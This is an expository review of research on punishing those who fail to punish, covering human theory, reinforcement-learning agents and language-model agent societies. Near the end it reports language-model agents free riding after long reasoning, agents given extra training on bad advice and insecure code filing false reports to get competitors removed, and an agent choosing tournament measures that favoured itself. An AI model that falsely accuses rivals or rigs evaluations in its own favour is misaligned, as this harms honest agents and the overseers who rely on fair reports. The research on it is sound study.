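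If people do disapprove, even a mild reaction could be enough. In the band of 30 with c = 5, a member who never punished saved 0.29 a round but lost 11.3 when each of the others could take away 1. The loss would still exceed the saving if each person's disapproval hurt about a fortieth as much. If only five people heard about the leniency, each one's disapproval would have to hurt about a seventh as much. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* argues similarly that mild first-order punishments, such as disapproval, work only if people apply them often and consistently, and that offenders will probably carry on if only a few people object.

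Gossip could also end the chain of punishment early. People who enjoy complaining about a lenient neighbour will do it without being threatened, so nobody has to punish those who keep quiet. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's "little morality" worked in the same way. If so, people would punish offenders partly to protect their own reputations, and the group would not need fines for leniency or any third step.

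## Punishment of non-punishers among artificial agents

Artificial agents are useful for testing theories of punishment because researchers can set their payoffs, change one rule at a time and record everything the agents do. The experiments use two kinds of agent. Reinforcement learning agents start with no knowledge of the game and learn to repeat whatever earns them reward. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, act on written instructions and on what they learned from human text.

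Boyd and Richerson's conditions carry over fairly directly to learning agents, because behaviour that earns more becomes more common among them too. But a learning agent has to discover by trial and error that leniency is unprofitable, and the loss comes only after much else has happened. The conditions apply to language models only if payoffs guide what the models do. A model may punish regardless of payoff, because it was instructed to or because people in its training text do. A model that follows an instruction to punish non-punishers has understood the rule, but the rule may still be unstable. To test stability, researchers have to leave agents free to stop punishing and see whether they continue.

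### Learning agents punish when it pays

In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) had five learning agents play the prisoner's dilemma in pairs, over 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a member of another pair (third-party punishment) or both, depending on the version.

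Every agent had a public reputation score. Cooperating raised the score by 1 and punishing a defector raised it by 2, while defecting lowered it by 1 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In some versions, agents used these scores to choose partners, so an agent that punished defectors could benefit by attracting more partners.

Punishing took 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target, but an agent that punished a defector also received a bounty, and the size of that bounty determined the outcome.

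| Bounty | Punisher's net result | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed |
| 12 | +2 | Agents learned to punish, and cooperation spread in every version |

With the smaller bounty, reputation and partner choice together did not make up for a loss of 3. This fits the theory, since an agent that did not punish a defector faced no penalty and its score stayed the same. The experiment is evidence against one proposed substitute for second-order punishment, at least in this form, but it does not test second-order punishment itself.

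With the larger bounty, third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together led to the most. Yet agents limited to direct punishment earned more in total. At first they often punished cooperators, and cooperation rose sharply only around episode 350. By then they had learned to punish only defectors, and they punished less as defectors became rare. Under third-party punishment, cooperation spread early, and Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that agents therefore met too few defectors to learn whom to punish. These agents kept punishing some cooperators, which destroyed 13 points each time.

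### Practice on a harmless berry

If agents need offenders to practise punishing, a pointless rule might help by creating more offenders. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found this effect in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Groups of eight agents, drawn from a population of 12, moved around a two-dimensional world eating berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. An agent that ate a poisonous berry began, a hundred time steps later, to get only 1 point from each further berry. By then it had eaten so many others that it could hardly learn which berry had caused the harm.

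Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the agent firing it and 35 from the target. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the others saw that agent change colour. Whoever then hit the marked agent with the beam collected 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. Köster and colleagues compared groups with no taboo, groups with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and groups with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

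Agents learned to avoid the poison only when it was taboo. After the early stages of learning, agents with this taboo earned more in total than those without one, even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. Groups with the extra, pointless taboo did even better for a time, but their advantage did not last to the end of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, these groups were significantly ahead in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

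The extra taboo helped because agents can use the same skill to enforce any taboo. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, whereas obeying a taboo means recognising one particular berry. Two taboos produced more violations early on, so agents learned to punish well sooner, and reliable punishment then taught them to leave both berries alone. To check this, Köster and colleagues placed single agents in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or a marked agent. Those that had trained with the extra taboo were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

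In an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the second taboo tended to help more when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, but the benefit did not grow steadily. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing unmarked agents at random, while none with both taboos did.

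These agents face no second-order free-rider problem, because punishing a marked agent earns them 15 points. This reward serves the same purpose as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's "little morality", since agents gain by punishing rule-breakers and lose by punishing anyone else. The reward is the same for both berries, so agents have as much reason to enforce the pointless rule as the useful one. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the reward themselves and have not shown that punishment would evolve. They mention Henrich and Boyd's combination of higher-order punishment and slight conformity as one possible origin. They also conjecture that if lenient agents were marked in the same way, the others would learn to punish them too.

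That is probably right while the bounty lasts, because an agent would then gain by hitting any marked agent. Without the bounty, the conjecture looks doubtful. Sparing an offender would save an agent 20 points and lose it at most 35, since a mark disappears after one hit. The agent would therefore do better by being lenient unless the chance of being hit was above 20/35, or about 57 per cent. The penalty is much heavier among Boyd and Richerson's moralists, because every member's punishment adds to it.

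### Rules that show who would punish

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had already proposed a different benefit of such "silly rules", their name for rules that don't directly affect anyone else's welfare when followed. They argued that silly rules give people more chances to see whether others are willing to enforce rules at all.

The simulated agents estimate what share of their group would punish a violation, and leave if membership does not seem worthwhile. They do not learn from reward. Each interaction involves a victim, a bystander and an outsider, who breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but the victim and the bystander still learn something about how many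 punishers there are.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started each group with 100 members. Staying was worthwhile because 60 per cent of them were punishers, but members were very unsure of that percentage. In groups with few silly rules, many members left after some bad luck. When nine in ten interactions concerned silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. When only 40 per cent of members were punishers, members were better off leaving, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner than groups with few.

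The benefit disappears if enforcing silly rules takes much effort. Punishers in the model give up a little in every interaction to signal that they are punishers. With 60 per cent punishers, an important interaction is worth 0.2 to the victim, or 0.1 on average to a member who is the victim half the time. If there are nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher has to signal ten times to gain that 0.1, so membership is worthwhile only if each signal lowers the punisher's payoff by less than 0.01. In the simulations, a loss of 0.02 per signal quickly destroyed the groups with the most silly rules.

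In both studies, silly rules help only agents that still have something to learn, either how to punish or whether others will. Boyd and Richerson's moralists know both from the start, so a pointless rule is pure waste for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise, but do not answer, the question of what would happen if many machines that ignore silly rules, such as self-driving cars, joined a human group. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others enforce rules.

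These are all fairly old results from small simulations. In a later study with learning agents, *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), the game deducts points from defectors, so the agents do no punishing themselves. The deduction is larger when a defector's neighbours contribute more. This design removes the second-order problem, much as an outside institution would.

### Language models with assigned strategies

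*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of Boyd and Richerson's strategies in language models. The study used Llama 3 70B, which newer models have long overtaken, to play eight characters who met in groups of four at a café or a pub. They had agreed to split the bill. Each could cooperate by ordering the budget meal or defect by ordering the expensive one, which the others would help pay for.

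Written instructions gave each character one of four strategies: moralist, cooperator-punisher, reluctant cooperator or easygoing cooperator. After the meal, characters could scold those who had ordered the expensive dish. In a second stage, moralists could punish anyone who had failed to scold, including cooperator-punishers who had not punished an easygoing cooperator. Each character then compared its total with that of another character chosen at random and might adopt that character's strategy.

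The researchers ran six simulations of ten meals each. In some, they fixed the loss from being punished at three or six times the loss from punishing, and in the others they let the model set both amounts.

| Loss from being punished : loss from punishing | Starting with 3 moralists and 2 reluctant cooperators | Starting with 2 moralists and 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators took over |
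| 3 : 1 | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | Everyone became a moralist |
| 6 : 1 | Everyone became a moralist | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

(Both societies also started with two cooperator-punishers and one easygoing cooperator.)

The characters ordered and punished as instructed, and moralists punished non-punishers. When penalties were explicit, the easygoing and reluctant cooperators disappeared. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues conclude that language models can reproduce the evolution of cooperation that the mathematical model predicts.

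The result provides little evidence about whether language models would keep such a rule going by themselves, because a formula decided when characters stopped punishing. It set the probability of copying another character at 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more the other had earned. A lead of 3 points gives a 95 per cent probability of copying. When nobody defects any more, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so d is zero and the probability is 50 per cent. The difference between the two societies, where moralists took over at 6 : 1 in one and at 3 : 1 in the other, is therefore probably due to chance, especially as each combination had only one run.

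### Cheats who punish their accusers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) gave agents more room to decide for themselves, turning Axelrod's norms game into a conversation between seven agents run by GPT-4, which is also well out of date now. Each agent either took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. Everyone then learned who had cheated and discussed the scores, and any agent could give up 20 points during the discussion to deduct 90 from another. The instructions specified how vengeful and how bold agents should be, but not whom they should punish.

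Horiguchi and colleagues report that metanorms emerged, in the sense of punishing those who do not punish cheating, but the episodes they describe involve punishing agents who did punish it. In two of ten runs with very bold and very vengeful agents, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents who punished cheating, judging that they were disrupting order. In two more runs, a cheat punished an honest agent for attacking another cheat. This is closer to the revenge and antisocial punishment seen in human experiments than to Axelrod's metanorm.

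It could still be a small example of a group enforcing a bad convention, in which agents accepted cheating and punished those who objected to it. But the agents did not have to punish anyone for tolerating an objector, and their instructions had made them bold and vengeful from the start.

Horiguchi and colleagues also let high-scoring agents pass on their traits for 40 generations. Punishment increased at first and then stabilised, while boldness and vengefulness fluctuated around middling values. In another version, the traits that evolved were short personality descriptions instead of numbers. Cheats soon disappeared in two of five trials but remained common in a third. Forty generations is very few, given that Axelrod's own game gave misleading answers to the same question after a hundred.

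### When models may choose whether to punish

Most experiments that let language models choose whether to punish have concerned first-order punishment. In the public goods game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents decided each round whether to join a group with sanctions or one without. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens, and could spend one to take three from another member or to give another member one. Ordinary language models kept contributions at 69 to 94 per cent, according to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Models trained to reason at length before answering managed only 27 to 63 per cent, and their written reasoning led them explicitly to free riding. The theory predicts this for players who work out their own interest, if nobody penalises them for leaving enforcement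 to others.

Agents that are allowed to write their own rules also avoid punishing each other themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on by discussion with rules that an evolutionary search produced. In 30 runs, the discussing agents never proposed that members should give something up to punish each other, although the evolutionary search did find such a rule. They often mentioned penalties but always left the simulation or an overseer to impose them. People in experiments have similarly preferred a common fund for punishment to punishing others themselves.

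When models do punish, it often fails to help:

- In four of the nine models that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could compare, the option to punish lowered contributions, whereas it raises them in human groups.
- In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), it lowered them slightly. Most of the models tested punished high contributors more than low ones, and agents showed almost no tendency to retaliate in the next round.
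- In a game about giving, by Vallinder and Hughes, agents run by Anthropic's Claude punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher for it, while agents run by Google's Gemini punished too much and lost resources.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), which describes the last of these, casts doubt on whether such experiments reveal what the models themselves value. The experimenters give the agents their goals, such as finishing with as many units as possible. The agents also learned from human text, so it is unsurprising that they punish in recognisably human ways.

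In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict people's reactions when someone breaks a social rule. They warn that the models may make human groups look more punitive and less tolerant than they are. This need not conflict with the results for the agents that never proposed peer punishment, because predicting what others will do is a different task from deciding what to do oneself. But the possible bias is a reason not to use simulated villagers as evidence of whether real villagers punish leniency.

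A better test would give agents payoffs but no instructions to punish, allow them to punish non-punishers in some groups but not in others, and run long enough to see whether enforcement fades. Each of the experiments above has some of these features, but none has all of them.

### Sanctions on agent platforms

The question is practical because companies now deploy agents that compete with each other, for example to market products on social media. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied how a platform could let such agents police each other. They simulated social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Agents could report others for breaking the platform's rules, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the reported agent.

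This resembles Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's game of expulsion, in which one vote was enough to expel a player and voting was free. But players in that game also punished anyone who voted against an innocent player, whereas here false accusers went unpunished. Half the agents in the main experiment had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the task. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, they filed many false reports against competitors, and the platform removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as the others. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because overfishing by others hurt them too.

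Removing every agent that filed a false report worked very well in some settings, but in one it did worse than removing agents at random, because honest agents also make mistakes. The most dependable method gave each agent a reliability score that started at 2/3, and counted each false report more heavily than the last. If the first false report counts three times as much as an accurate one and the second six times, the score drops to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. The platform investigated an agent only when the scores of those who reported it added up to at least 2/3, so an unreliable agent lost its influence without being expelled. This method came first or second in 11 of 12 settings.

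None of these versions penalises an agent for not reporting a violation it sees, so they do not use recursive punishment. Ye and Steinhardt leave incentives for more reporting to future work. Their results suggest that compulsory reporting would also give dishonest agents a better excuse for false accusations.

Other researchers would rather prevent violations than punish them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of every trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court. Its own experiments, in a world simulated over many game days, also favoured prevention. It mentions a further problem with letting agents design their own institutions. In an experiment by Anthropic, rival agents settled a territorial dispute with a performance tournament. The losers stood down, but the winner had chosen performance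 measures that favoured itself.
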